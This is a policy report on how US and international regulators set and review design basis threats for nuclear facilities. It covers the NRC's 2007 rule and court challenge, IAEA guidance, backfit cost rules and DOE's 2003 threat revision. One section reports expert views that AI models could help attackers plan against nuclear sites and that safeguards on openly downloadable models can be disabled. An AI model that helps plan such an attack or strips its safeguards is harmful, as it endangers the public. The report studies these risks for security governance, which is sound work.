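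Several commenters asked the NRC to define exactly where the company's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC said a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that it preferred to have guards, police and federal agencies coordinate their plans. The IAEA, by contrast, lists a clear limit on the operator's responsibility as one benefit of a DBT.

Others argued that if some attacks were too much for private guards, the federal government should take over the guarding. The NRC answered that it had no authority to do this or to demand troops. It cited its 1976 study, which found that federal guards would be no more effective than well-trained private ones. It also warned that having two chains of command inside a plant could cause confusion. It estimated that the change would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year.

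### The petition on air attack

The Committee to Bridge the Gap had asked for much more in a petition to the NRC on 23 July 2004 (PRM-73-12). It wanted the DBT to cover the capabilities that terrorists had shown in September 2001, with a margin of safety, and wanted security plans and mock attacks to match the stronger DBT. It also wanted plants to build "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables set some distance from important buildings, to protect them against a jumbo jet.

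The attorneys general of seven states supported the petition. The NRC received 845 comments on it, 528 of them form letters. About 820 of the comments on the DBT proposal also asked the NRC to consider beamhenges, which are shields against air attack, or something similar. The agency granted part of the petition in the 2005 proposal, which already contained some of the requested changes, but in 2007 it refused to add air attack to the DBT or require the shields.

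The NRC argued that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons. It added that a company using them would have to identify the plane as hostile and get permission to fire in the time available, and that firing would put people living nearby at risk. Other agencies had already strengthened cockpit doors, passenger screening and air patrols. If a plane still got through, the NRC relied on the plants' measures to limit the damage.

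Those measures began with the interim order of February 2002, which required plants to work out how to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after losing large areas to fire or explosion. Plants could rely on equipment they already had or could readily get. Inspectors found in 2002 and 2003 that plants' preparations differed significantly, so the NRC issued more guidance, asked plants to consider further measures by August 2005, and inspected them again. In June 2006 it ordered additional measures.

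The NRC also commissioned detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants. It reported that an aircraft attack was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. If an attack did both, it said, staff would have time to respond. In February 2009 it announced a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess how well their plants could withstand the crash of a large airliner. It still classed such a crash as beyond the design basis, and described the extra protection as a margin well above what safety required.

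Preparing to limit the damage from a crash is a lesser duty than providing high assurance that a plant can defend against an attack. The mock attackers who test a plant's guards normally stay within the DBT.

The NRC's reasons fit large aircraft much better than small drones. A drone might carry equipment or watch the guards without striking the plant, and stopping one does not necessarily require an air-defence missile. The vehicles in the 2007 DBT travel by land or water, so it does not expressly cover drones. In 2003 the threat staff recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air, because terrorists had made little use of that tactic against fixed sites. That finding was about past attacks, and cheap drones are a good reason to check it again.

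### The court's ruling

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had already sued the NRC for revising the DBT without following the proper rulemaking procedure. Public Citizen said the case became moot when the agency agreed to make a rule. The group then challenged that rule, together with the California group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York. In its brief, Public Citizen argued that the NRC had not adequately explained how it decided what private guards could reasonably handle, and that in setting this limit the agency had unlawfully put cost ahead of public protection.

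The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge on 24 July 2009, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The court was reviewing whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, and could not substitute its own judgement. Hall, writing for the majority, held that the private-guard test was not new. The NRC had never set it out in one place, but one could infer it from the earlier rules, which covered only attackers whom guards could engage.

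Hall considered an aircraft more like a missile than a truck, because guards can confront people who drive into a plant but not attackers who have died in a crash. She also held that the NRC could rely on other agencies to prevent aircraft attacks, especially as it was working with them and had required plants to limit the damage. She noted that the first of the twelve factors was a historical event, so Congress could hardly have meant the list as a set of threats to copy into the rule.

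The petitioners made a good point that since 1994 the NRC had required plants to install barriers that could also protect against vehicle bombs, and that these work whether or not a guard can confront the driver. A beamhenge would be a barrier too. Hall answered that the NRC had required the 1994 barriers as a matter of prudence, not because adequate protection required them. In her view, once the agency had placed air attack outside the DBT, it did not have to consider barriers against it in that rulemaking. This is a reasonable account of the NRC's legal duties, but it means that, under a test based on what guards can fight, the agency did not have to consider a structure that needs no guards.

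Judge Thomas accepted the private-guard test but thought excluding air attacks was arbitrary. In his partial dissent, he wrote that nobody disputed the threat, and that the NRC's reassuring conclusion contradicted every study in the administrative record. Those studies, some of which the NRC had commissioned, found that some plants might not withstand a large airliner. The majority acknowledged these findings but thought it plausible that other agencies would stop most attacks and that the plants' preparations would probably prevent serious harm. Its ruling shows that the NRC's explanation was legally sufficient, but is much weaker evidence that a plant would survive an attack.

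### Does the state cover the rest?

Critics can fairly say that the DBT reflects what the industry can afford to defeat rather than what attackers can do. The NRC reduced the vehicle bomb to the size NEI had proposed, and its commissioners removed weapons that their staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. The Department of Energy, which runs comparable sites, used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers and assess vehicle bombs. Yet GAO found that the department's DBT for sabotage included weapons that the NRC had left out, and that adding them to the NRC's DBT would have required plants to take substantial further measures.

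The industry did not simply choose its own attacker, as the claim about affordability might suggest. The number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb both rose, and the active insider stayed in the DBT despite NEI's estimate of the cost. The NRC denied that cost had defined the DBT in the 2007 rule, and Hall found no evidence in the record that it had. But the court was reviewing that rule, not the 2003 votes. GAO found that individual commissioners had emphasised different factors in those votes, including cost.

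The NRC's defence is that the state is responsible for defending against stronger attacks. For airliner attacks, it could name the agencies responsible and the steps they had taken. In March 2006 it held an exercise with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the FBI to confirm who would do what.

The defence is weaker for a ground attack with one of the weapons that the commissioners removed. Someone would have to stop the attackers before they destroyed vital equipment, and the NRC had no power to send troops. Two commenters warned that outside help might not arrive in time, particularly in large cities. The NRC replied that outside responders' capabilities were beyond the scope of the rule, and pointed to joint reviews, led by Homeland Security, of plants and local emergency services. GAO reported that the department had completed reviews at 14 of the country's 65 plant sites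 by December 2005. The NRC's mock attacks did not directly test the outside response.

The NRC also expected a plant's own guards to keep fighting a stronger force, though less effectively. They might well succeed, but once an attack is moved outside the DBT, the company no longer has a duty to prove that they would. For the removed weapons, the public record does not show that any other body took on that duty.

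## How do IAEA guidelines keep the threat current?

Each country chooses its own DBT, and no international body approves it. A treaty commits its members to basing protection on a current view of the threat, but they decide how capable an attacker to assume and how often to reassess the threat. The IAEA publishes a detailed method for doing this, but governments don't have to follow it.

### What binds a state and what is advice

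Members of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment to the treaty in July 2005 that added a list of fundamental principles. The amendment took effect in 2016. Under Principle G, which the IAEA quotes in its 2021 guide to threat assessment, a state's physical protection should be "based on the State's current evaluation of the threat". Members must apply the principles as far as is reasonable and practicable. Principle G doesn't mention a design basis threat or set a deadline for renewing the evaluation, so a government might argue that a three-year-old assessment is still current, though it could hardly argue that for a fifteen-year-old one.

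The advice to use a DBT comes from the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, document INFCIRC/225. The fourth revision introduced the concept in 1999, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a history from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The current version is the fifth revision (Rev. 5), published in 2011 as *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues note in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* that Rev. 5 was the first version to recommend protecting digital systems used for physical protection and nuclear safety.

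Rev. 5 is advice, but other rules can make it a requirement. A US export regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, requires written assurances from the receiving government that its protection is at least comparable to Rev. 5. Some national regulations and some agreements between two or three countries also refer to it. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites this as evidence that governments see Rev. 5 as more authoritative than the IAEA's other security guidance.

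The detailed rules on reviewing a DBT are in separate guidance, which the IAEA first published in 2009 and replaced in 2021. Because these rules are separate, a government can accept Rev. 5 in a trade agreement without promising to follow the suggested review schedule. IAEA experts will examine a country's arrangements only if its government asks.

### Who writes the threat assessment

The IAEA tells governments to assign responsibilities before the work begins. Intelligence agencies, the police, the armed forces, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator may all have relevant knowledge, but few of them know both how attackers behave and how a nuclear plant works. *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009) recommended giving all the DBT work to the authority that would use the result to regulate plants. The IAEA's 2021 guide lets governments divide the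 work as long as the roles are clear.

Operators can report threats specific to their sites. If the regulator asks, they also comment on what a proposed DBT would cost and how it would affect safety and operations. The IAEA puts cost in a later step than the intelligence analysis, which resembles the separation GAO wanted at the NRC. But it doesn't tell governments to use different staff for the two steps, so following the guide might not prevent the overlap GAO criticised.

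The assessment covers each attacker's motivation, intention and capability. Motivation is the reason for acting, such as money, ideology, a grievance or coercion. Intention is what the attacker wants to do, for example steal material, sabotage a plant or embarrass its operator. Capability includes numbers, organisation, skills, equipment, money and inside help. The IAEA asks analysts to record how reliable each source is, because later decisions to drop an attacker from consideration depend on that reliability.

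### Screening out attackers

Officials first screen out attackers who lack the capability to cause the radiological consequences that the state has defined as unacceptable. In its 2009 guide, the IAEA expected this step to remove only the least capable attackers.

Officials then look at motivation and intention. They may drop a capable attacker only if it seems to have neither, and even then they should check whether its known motives are consistent with causing such harm and whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose a criminal gang has never shown interest in nuclear sites. Because it wants money, it may be unlikely to cause a radiation release, but it could still want to steal material and sell it. Officials might therefore drop the gang from a sabotage DBT but keep it in one for theft.

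Officials should write down why they excluded each attacker and reconsider the exclusion if new information undermines the reason. Recording the reason makes updating much easier. For example, if officials wrote that a gang had "no one with the necessary computer skills", the next team knows to reconsider the gang if it gains those skills. With only "not credible" on file, the team would have to repeat the analysis.

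### Where policy enters

After describing the remaining attackers, officials adjust the description for policy reasons. Besides caution, cost and public confidence, they may consider neighbouring countries' confidence in the state's security, threats in those countries, and how well the state protects other dangerous assets such as chemicals and explosives.

The IAEA warned in 2009 that concern about cost should not lead to "an understatement of the threat". Its 2021 guide still allows cost–benefit considerations to reduce attackers' assumed capabilities but leaves out this warning. It also drops an instruction to document the assumptions and decisions made throughout the development of a DBT. Under the new guide, governments should still keep records of the threat assessment and their reasons for excluding attackers, but there is no equivalent instruction for policy adjustments.

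In an invented example, the intelligence supports a group of eight attackers, but officials reduce it to six because of cost. If they don't record the reduction, their successors may treat six as the intelligence estimate at the next review and cut it again. With a good record, the successors could reconsider the cost decision separately from the intelligence, for instance if better equipment has made it cheaper to stop eight people.

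### Issuing the DBT

Before the DBT takes effect, the responsible authority should consider comments from other authorities and affected parties, then make the final decision itself. The IAEA noted in 2009 that a state could put the DBT into a legally binding instrument or issue it as an administrative instruction. The regulator then gives the DBT to operators who have a legitimate need for it.

The IAEA describes what follows:

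1. The operator and regulator work out credible attack scenarios from the DBT.
2. The operator designs protection against them and describes it in a security plan.
3. The regulator evaluates the plan.
4. If approval is required, the operator can run the facility once the regulator has given it.

The 2021 guide includes a model DBT, which is a blank form. It has separate columns for armed and unarmed attackers, and rows for their number, funding, inside help, willingness to kill or die, technical skills and computer skills. A government could fill in every row and still assume a very weak attacker, because the IAEA sets no minimum.

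### Attacks above the DBT

The two guides differ on how to handle attackers too strong for the operator. Under the IAEA's 2009 guide, the operator was mainly responsible for attackers up to the DBT, and the state for those between the DBT and a higher maximum that the state also chose. Nobody would develop protection specifically for threats above that maximum, although existing measures might help.

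In the first section's example, credible attackers went up to level 8 and the DBT was set at 6. Under the 2009 scheme, the government could set its maximum at 7 and plan for that level, but nobody would plan specifically for level 8. The 2021 guide has only the DBT and no maximum above it, so the state is mainly responsible for both levels 7 and 8. The IAEA wants the state's contingency plan to cover threats beyond the DBT and to coordinate the state's response with the operator's.

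The newer wording is better for accountability because it doesn't explicitly allow the state to leave no one responsible for defending against a credible attacker. But assigning responsibility doesn't provide the police or soldiers needed to carry it out. The older diagram at least made clear that a government might not pay for protection against everything its analysts considered possible.

### When a lighter description is enough

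A representative threat statement describes likely attackers in less detail than a DBT, and a regulator uses it to write specific security rules. The process for developing one resembles that for a DBT but is usually less rigorous, may involve fewer organisations, and doesn't tailor the attacker to a particular site. The regulator works out attack scenarios, decides which measures would stop them, and tells operators to install those measures.

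Under Rev. 5, states should consider a DBT particularly for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences and for theft of Category I nuclear material, the most sensitive class. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives the Category I thresholds as 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of unirradiated uranium-235 enriched to at least 20%. A representative statement suits sites where an attack would do less harm, such as those using some radioactive sources outside the nuclear power industry.

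For lower-consequence sites, the IAEA still suggests considering a DBT in any of these cases:

- an attacker is known to intend a malicious act
- a highly capable attacker exists whose intentions are unknown
- the assessment is too uncertain, because the data are scarce or the sources weak.

The choice affects who has to act when the threat changes. An operator using a DBT can compare the new attacker with its security design and look for the cheapest effective fix. An operator following prescribed measures may not know which attacker they were meant to stop, so it has to wait for the regulator to change the rules. Prescribed measures are simpler for a small company, but they make it much more important that the regulator keeps track of the threat.

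In 2009 the IAEA said that limited money or expertise was not a reason to forgo a DBT. The newer guide says that such limits might influence the choice, though a state that needs the extra assurance should find the resources. A government with a small regulator therefore has slightly more room to choose the lighter approach.

### When to review the threat

The IAEA's 2009 guide let each authority choose how often to hold a formal review. The authority could consider how stable the threat was, how much margin the DBT contained and what resources were available. The 2021 guide gives 12–18 months as an example of a suitable interval between reviews. The review covers the threat assessment and any DBTs or representative threat statements, and follows the same process as the original assessment.

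Some changes should prompt consideration of an earlier review:

- an event anywhere that significantly changes the threat or how officials see it, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear material
- a change in law, policy or international arrangements that affects who is responsible for what
- a new type of facility or use of material that could change the consequences of an attack
- a proposal from a competent authority, a technical or scientific support organisation, or an operator.

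The first item covers events like the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that investigators never identified the insider who damaged the plant. They did find that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium expanded surveillance and made wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present. Other countries could ask whether they had underestimated insiders without waiting for an incident of their own.

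A new reactor fuel could be a reason to review a DBT even if attackers are no more capable than before. NTI wants countries to revisit their DBTs for high-assay low-enriched uranium, a more highly enriched fuel intended for many advanced reactors. This fuel may change what a thief could gain or how much harm sabotage could cause.

After a review, officials may change nothing. If the assessment no longer covers all credible threats adequately, they should revise it, and if the changes are "substantial and fundamental" they should also revise the DBT. This threshold for revising the DBT spares operators from redesigning their security after every small change in the intelligence. But the DBT could gradually become outdated if officials compare each assessment only with the previous one and find each change too small to matter. They can avoid this by comparing the new assessment with the one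 used to set the current DBT.

Frequent reviews are not enough on their own. The NRC's threat staff report more often than the IAEA suggests, but the commissioners can still turn down their proposals, as they did in 2009.

| Subject | 2009 guide | 2021 guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular review | Each authority chooses the interval | Gives 12–18 months as an example |
| Who might propose an early review | An interested party | An authority, a technical or scientific support organisation, or an operator |
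| Cost | May lower the DBT, but should not lead officials to understate the threat | May lower the DBT, with no such warning |
| Highest attacker the state plans for | The state sets a maximum | No separate maximum |
| Lighter alternative to a DBT | "Alternative threat statement", described briefly | Representative threat statement, with its own four-step process |
| Computer attacks | Computer skills listed among attackers' attributes | Also covers combined physical and computer attacks, and tampering through suppliers |

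### What operators must check again

In 2009 the IAEA advised authorities to assess, as a separate step after changing a DBT, whether existing protection is adequate against the new attacker. In 2021 it included a similar duty among the regulator's general responsibilities, which include making sure that operators review their security and emergency arrangements.

It makes sense to start with the operator's attack scenarios, because a more capable attacker can make their estimates of timing and detection wrong. If the protection no longer works, the operator has to change its security plan and get any required approval. It may also need to revise its plans for working with the police and emergency services. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website on disarmament, lists exercises to evaluate a plant's protection among the state responsibilities in Rev. 5.

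Neither guide gives operators a deadline for finishing this work. A new barrier may take much longer to build than a new procedure takes to write, so a single international deadline would make little sense. But without a national deadline, a government could keep its DBT up to date while its plants remained prepared only for the threat in the old one. The NRC dealt with this problem by setting an eighteen-month limit after April 2003, and its interim measures provided protection in the meantime.

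Some new capabilities need a response before the DBT can be revised, so the IAEA advises authorities to have a way to share threat information quickly with operators, who in turn should report anything they hear informally. Governments can also agree in advance on several alert levels and the extra measures operators will take at each.

These measures save time because nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency. They work best when an attack becomes more likely but the attackers' methods are familiar. Extra guards or more frequent patrols may be the wrong response to a new method, and officials still have to work out what would help.

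### What the next revision could change

The IAEA is now revising Rev. 5, the first update in more than a decade. NTI argues that the current text puts too little emphasis on continuously monitoring threats, telling operators about them and checking that protection keeps up. NTI proposes wording on all three, including monitoring how operators respond. If member states accept this wording, duties now mostly in the less authoritative guides would move into the document that governments cite in agreements.

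NTI also wants every DBT to include capabilities and tactics that attackers have demonstrated in the country or nearby. That would leave governments less room for judgement. The NRC's screening criteria, for example, allow staff to discount a weapon seen only in a civil war. Under NTI's wording, a country next to that war would have to include the weapon in its DBT. The rule would make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient threat, but it could also make governments plan for weapons that a terrorist group would struggle to obtain outside the war.

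For nuclear power plants and Category I material, NTI proposes a minimum threat that includes a well-placed insider and a modest, well-armed group that could split into teams and work with the insider. The minimum would also cover cyber attacks, drones, and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used. It would fill in much of what the model DBT leaves blank. But NTI would put it in the detailed guides, so it would still be advice, and governments would have plenty of freedom to decide how many attackers make up a "modest" group.

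### AI as an input to the assessment

In two online meetings in July and October 2025, nuclear security experts and AI developers discussed how general-purpose AI models could help someone steal Category I material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Case Lackner and Kara reported the results for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Participants expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning an attack, because it can quickly collect and interpret large amounts of public technical information. It may help less with the attack itself, because attackers would probably still have to get inside the highest-risk facilities.

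The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats rather than a source of entirely new ones. The Forum, an industry body for AI developers, organised the meetings with the Vienna Center, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Both papers rely on expert judgement, not tests of how much AI improves people's planning. Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sort through large amounts of data.

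NTI goes further and includes automated drone swarms among the dangers that AI could increase. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Vienna paper, which focused on general-purpose generative models and said that other types of AI could pose risks.

The findings of the Vienna paper and the Forum's update fit into the IAEA's existing method, though neither discusses DBTs. Assessors already consider an attacker's planning ability, knowledge of the target, computer skills and ability to deceive or recruit staff. AI could improve these for several types of attacker without increasing their numbers or giving them better weapons. Officials would therefore need to change only some rows of a DBT, which would probably be more useful than adding a separate attacker called "AI".

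The capability screen may need the most attention. A small group that officials once dropped because it couldn't understand a facility's technical documents might now be able to understand them with an AI model's help. The group would still need people, equipment and a way in, so this help is a reason to reconsider it but doesn't prove that it belongs in the DBT.

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear side will bear most of the responsibility for managing these risks. AI developers can try to stop their models from helping, but attackers can disable the safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers also can't design safeguards for every facility, especially when much of the relevant security information is secret. These are good reasons, although the Forum funded the meetings behind the paper. In its own update, however, the Forum wrote that it was uncertain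 which industry was better placed to act.

Secrecy also makes it hard for AI companies to tell whether their models are dangerous. Without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, they may test for the wrong abilities or set arbitrary limits. The Forum wants to work with governments on shared descriptions of plausible threats, and to develop tests that don't require classified information. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings between the two fields. The meetings could help assessors learn about a new ability before an attacker uses it, but somebody would still have to put that knowledge into the formal review. An AI developer would have counted as an "interested party" under the 2009 guide. The IAEA's newer examples of who might propose a review don't include AI developers, so a developer may have to go through an operator or a government agency.

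Case Lackner and Kara also argue that a "static, checklist approach" cannot keep up with rapidly changing models. That is a particular problem for countries using representative threat statements, because their operators follow prescribed measures.

Governments might reduce the help that AI gives attackers by publishing less about nuclear facilities. That could protect a plant without changing its DBT, though people would still have the documents they've already copied. It would also deprive local residents and outside experts of information they use to question whether a plant is safe.

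## Who paid for the revisions, and could cost count?

The IAEA lets a government assume a weaker attacker because a stronger one would cost too much to stop. US law does not let the NRC consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. If the NRC wants more than that from an existing plant, it normally has to show that the extra protection is worth the money. A company facing an expensive new requirement therefore has a strong interest in whether the NRC classifies it as part of adequate protection or as an addition to it.

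### How the backfit rule works

The cost test is in the backfit rule (10 C.F.R. § 50.109). A backfit can change a licensed plant's design, equipment or operating procedures. Judge Mikva set out the rule's history in the leading case, the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The first version, from 1970, allowed backfits that gave "substantial, additional protection", without a comparison of costs and benefits.

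Few people were satisfied with that version. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that this version had not required regulators to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, an NRC task force chairman complained that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe.

Later in 1985 the NRC added a cost test. Its staff had to show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the increase justified the direct and indirect costs. They had to consider nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of shutting down the plant during the work, and whether the added complexity could affect safety.

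In an invented example, a new barrier costs a plant $50 million. Without it, attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and the barrier would stop them. The expected benefit is $2 million a year, or $40 million over twenty years without discounting, so the barrier fails the cost-benefit test. If the yearly chance were 1 in 5,000, the benefit would be $80 million and the barrier would pass. Nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack that precisely. But if the NRC decides that adequate protection requires the barrier, the plant has to build it regardless of the calculation.

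### The 1987 ruling

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 rule, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit. The court disagreed but struck down the rule anyway because of how the NRC interpreted the exceptions.

The rule exempted backfits from cost–benefit analysis if a plant needed them to comply with existing requirements or to avoid "undue risk", the NRC's other term for a lack of adequate protection. But the NRC said the exemption did not cover backfits based on new interpretations of undue risk. It told the court that cost would never excuse a plant from meeting the standard, but that a cost–benefit analysis would apply when the agency set a new one.

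Mikva held that this broke the Atomic Energy Act, which he read as having two tiers. Section 182(a) requires adequate protection, and the NRC may not consider cost when defining adequate protection or enforcing it at a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Section 161 lets the NRC demand more than adequate protection. Because the agency doesn't have to use this power, it may consider cost when it does.

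The court argued mainly that section 182(a) mentions only health and safety, and that Congress had shown as early as 1936 that it knew how to order a cost–benefit analysis when it wanted one. Mikva also cited a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, which had reasoned that people's need for a reactor's electricity does not make it safer. Judge Williams agreed that cost could count in the upper tier, but he declined to join the long discussion of the lower tier because the two sides did not dispute what section 182(a) meant.

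The court accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. It let the NRC decide how much risk was acceptable, barring it only from considering cost. This leaves the NRC a lot of room for judgement when the risk comes from attackers who choose their own numbers and weapons.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended the rule in 1988 to state clearly that it would not consider economic costs when ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection, or when making a plant comply with existing requirements. According to ELR's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), the court found the amended rule valid on its face (as written).

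Cost still decides questions in the upper tier. In November 2013, CRS reported, NRC staff concluded that moving spent fuel more quickly from cooling pools into dry casks would bring only a minor safety benefit, which would not justify the expected cost. Others, including the New York attorney general's office, thought the NRC had underestimated the risk of an accident in the pools. The cost would have been irrelevant if the staff had thought adequate protection required the faster transfer.

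### How the NRC used the exception in 2007

The NRC did no backfit analysis for the 2007 DBT rule because it was redefining adequate protection. One commenter accepted that this exception existed but argued that the NRC had to document why it applied. The agency cited the higher threat level behind the 2003 orders, the intelligence reports it had followed since, and what it had learned from putting the orders into practice. These are reasons for expecting a more capable attacker, and the NRC did not have to show that stopping that attacker was worth the cost.

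The NRC published a separate regulatory analysis of the costs and benefits of the alternatives. It compared the rule that made the revision permanent with the orders already in force, so it left out the money that plants had spent since April 2003, including the largest costs of the revision.

The NRC agreed that it could not legally consider economic factors when setting the level of adequate protection, and said it had not done so. But it added that decisions about how to implement the DBT, as described in the restricted adversary characteristics documents and regulatory guides, might consider the relative cost of different methods.

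Considering cost is reasonable if two methods would both stop the same attacker, since choosing the cheaper one doesn't weaken the plant. Removing a weapon from the attacker's assumed equipment because defending against it is expensive would be much harder to reconcile with the 1987 ruling. The restricted documents contain both the details of the attacker and guidance on compliance, so the public cannot check which kind of decision the NRC has made.

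### Why companies argue about the attacker

A licensee that thinks a DBT is too expensive gains little by saying so after the NRC has adopted it. It can do better by arguing beforehand that terrorists are unlikely to use a particular weapon, or that private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against it. Both may be good arguments, but a company worried mainly about cost would also make them.

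Brian, speaking for a watchdog group in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, accused the industry of inappropriate influence. But companies would have this incentive even if everyone at the NRC behaved properly.

Some commenters on the 2007 rule suspected that the private-guard test was really about cost. In reply, the NRC cited the legal limits on guards' weapons. Those limits have little bearing on how many attackers a plant should be prepared to face, because a company can lawfully hire more guards. If intelligence pointed to a larger force than the NRC had assumed, it would be hard to explain without mentioning money why a company couldn't reasonably be expected to defend against it.

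The ban on considering cost still has a benefit. Once the NRC has defined the attacker that plants must defend against, a company in financial trouble cannot ask for a weaker one than its competitors face. A plant that falls short must improve even if a cost–benefit analysis would not justify the improvement.

### What plants changed and spent

The DBT orders of April 2003 required plants to enlarge their guard forces, increase patrols, and add security posts and barriers. Plants also had to check vehicles farther from important buildings, improve training and communications, coordinate more closely with police and the armed forces, and screen employees more thoroughly. Unlike building a barrier, hiring and training more guards commits the company to paying for as long as the requirement lasts.

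In 2014 CRS reported an industry count of more than 5,000 guards at the country's 65 nuclear plant sites, or about 75 per site across all shifts. Industry representatives gave this figure in reply to critics who thought the guard forces were too small. Working out how many of those guards the new DBT added would require a comparable count from before September 2001.

The available cost figures are forecasts. GAO published in 2006 an estimate that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had made in 2003 for the violent insider requirement. Across 65 sites, it would come to $325 million a year for personnel, plus $130 million to $520 million at the start for equipment. These totals are only a rough guide to what plants paid, because NEI opposed the requirement when it made the estimate, and the commissioners later softened the requirement.

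### When the same department sets the threat and pays

The Department of Energy (DOE) sets the DBT for the laboratories and plants that handle nuclear weapons and their materials. It owns these sites and pays contractors to run them, so DOE itself pays more when it assumes a stronger attacker. The NRC's backfit rule doesn't apply to them. Each site's security plan states how much risk DOE and the contractor are willing to accept.

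According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, DOE's weapons agency and its clean-up office expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security in fiscal year 2004. Within hours of the September 2001 attacks, DOE ordered its sites to a higher alert level, which added nearly 30 security measures. The higher alert levels cost each site between $18,000 and almost $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, mostly on guards' overtime. Over a full year, that would be about $0.9 million to $10.4 million per site.

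The alert also took time that guards would have spent preparing for a stronger attacker. DOE's inspector general found that long hours had caused fatigue, made it harder to keep staff, and reduced training and mock attacks. Most sites hadn't tested the extra measures as a whole with computer models or full-scale exercises, so DOE knew much more about their cost than their effectiveness.

In October 2001 the Secretary of Energy ordered every site to prevent attackers from gaining access to certain nuclear materials at all, a stricter aim than some sites had been pursuing. Some sites that didn't already protect material this way estimated that full compliance would cost about $30 million to $200 million. They didn't finish the work, partly because of the cost and partly because they disagreed about what the order meant.

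### Why DOE's new DBT took so long

DOE issued its revised DBT on 20 May 2003, three weeks after the NRC's. GAO counted 21 months of work, and one of the two main reasons it gave for the delay was that DOE was waiting for the Postulated Threat, an assessment by the intelligence agencies of who might attack a nuclear weapons site. The agencies had planned to finish it in April 2002 but did not release it until January 2003, because they had other urgent work after the September 11 attacks and argued over how large and capable future terrorist groups would be and what resources it would take to stop them.

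The argument over resources took place during the threat assessment itself, but in the IAEA's method, officials consider cost only later, when they turn the assessment into a DBT. If analysts are already worrying about the budget during the assessment, separating the two documents does much less to protect the intelligence from financial pressure.

GAO also blamed DOE's policy process, which sought consensus among its offices and contractors. The process normally allowed 60 days for comments on a proposal and another 60 for resolving disagreements. DOE went through four drafts between May 2002 and April 2003, and only the last took account of the finished Postulated Threat. DOE's policy director for security said the department had moved as fast as possible given the late intelligence and its own rules. GAO accepted that the intelligence was late, but noted that DOE had been working on the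 DBT for most of that time anyway. Meanwhile, sites officially had to defend only against the attacker described in 1999, a description officials already considered out of date.

Officials at all levels told GAO that concern about resources had strongly influenced the new DBT. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. In its own analysis of earlier DBTs, DOE had found that budgets and politics also seemed to have influenced the number of attackers.

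DOE could discuss cost openly at every stage, yet the argument over cost still extended to how the attacker was described. This is evidence against the theory that the legal ban on considering cost drives the pressure on the NRC's DBT. The simpler explanation is that whoever pays for the defence has a reason to want the DBT to describe a weaker attacker. The ban may have made people at the NRC less willing to say so.

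### A smaller attacker than the intelligence supported

DOE assumed a larger terrorist group in the 2003 DBT than in the 1999 version, but for most sites the group was significantly smaller than the one in the Postulated Threat. Only sites and operations handling nuclear weapons had to prepare for a force near the low end of the intelligence agencies' range. For the other sites with the most sensitive material, DOE assumed roughly the same number of attackers as it had in the early 1980s.

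DOE's security office gave GAO three reasons:

- It believed that the Postulated Threat applied only to sites with complete weapons or test devices. GAO found that the document covered nuclear material as well, without distinguishing between them.
- It said the larger numbers were a worldwide worst case over ten years, while DOE was planning for five years and for sites inside the United States. GAO noted that the new assessment had stopped distinguishing between attackers at home and abroad.
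- It treated the assessment as a reference guide that it did not have to copy. The document itself said that it should not dictate security requirements alone, but in 1999 DOE had adopted the previous assessment's number exactly.

The shorter planning period is DOE's best argument, because a department that revises its DBT regularly doesn't need to prepare now for an attacker expected in ten years. But the argument holds only if sites can adapt quickly. Most sites estimated that they would need two to five years to meet the new DBT, even with enough funding. The slowest would be ready in about 2008, when the five-year forecast ended.

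DOE's "graded threat approach" required sites with more attractive targets to plan for more attackers. Some officials at DOE and the Defense Department objected that the value of the target should not change the description of the threat. A government can sensibly spend more on protecting a complete weapon than on protecting material. But if it does so by assuming fewer attackers at sites that hold only material, readers may mistake the lower number for an intelligence finding. GAO was also unconvinced that the absence of finished weapons justified a lower number at sites where an attack could cause a nuclear explosion.

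### Missed deadlines and incomplete budgets

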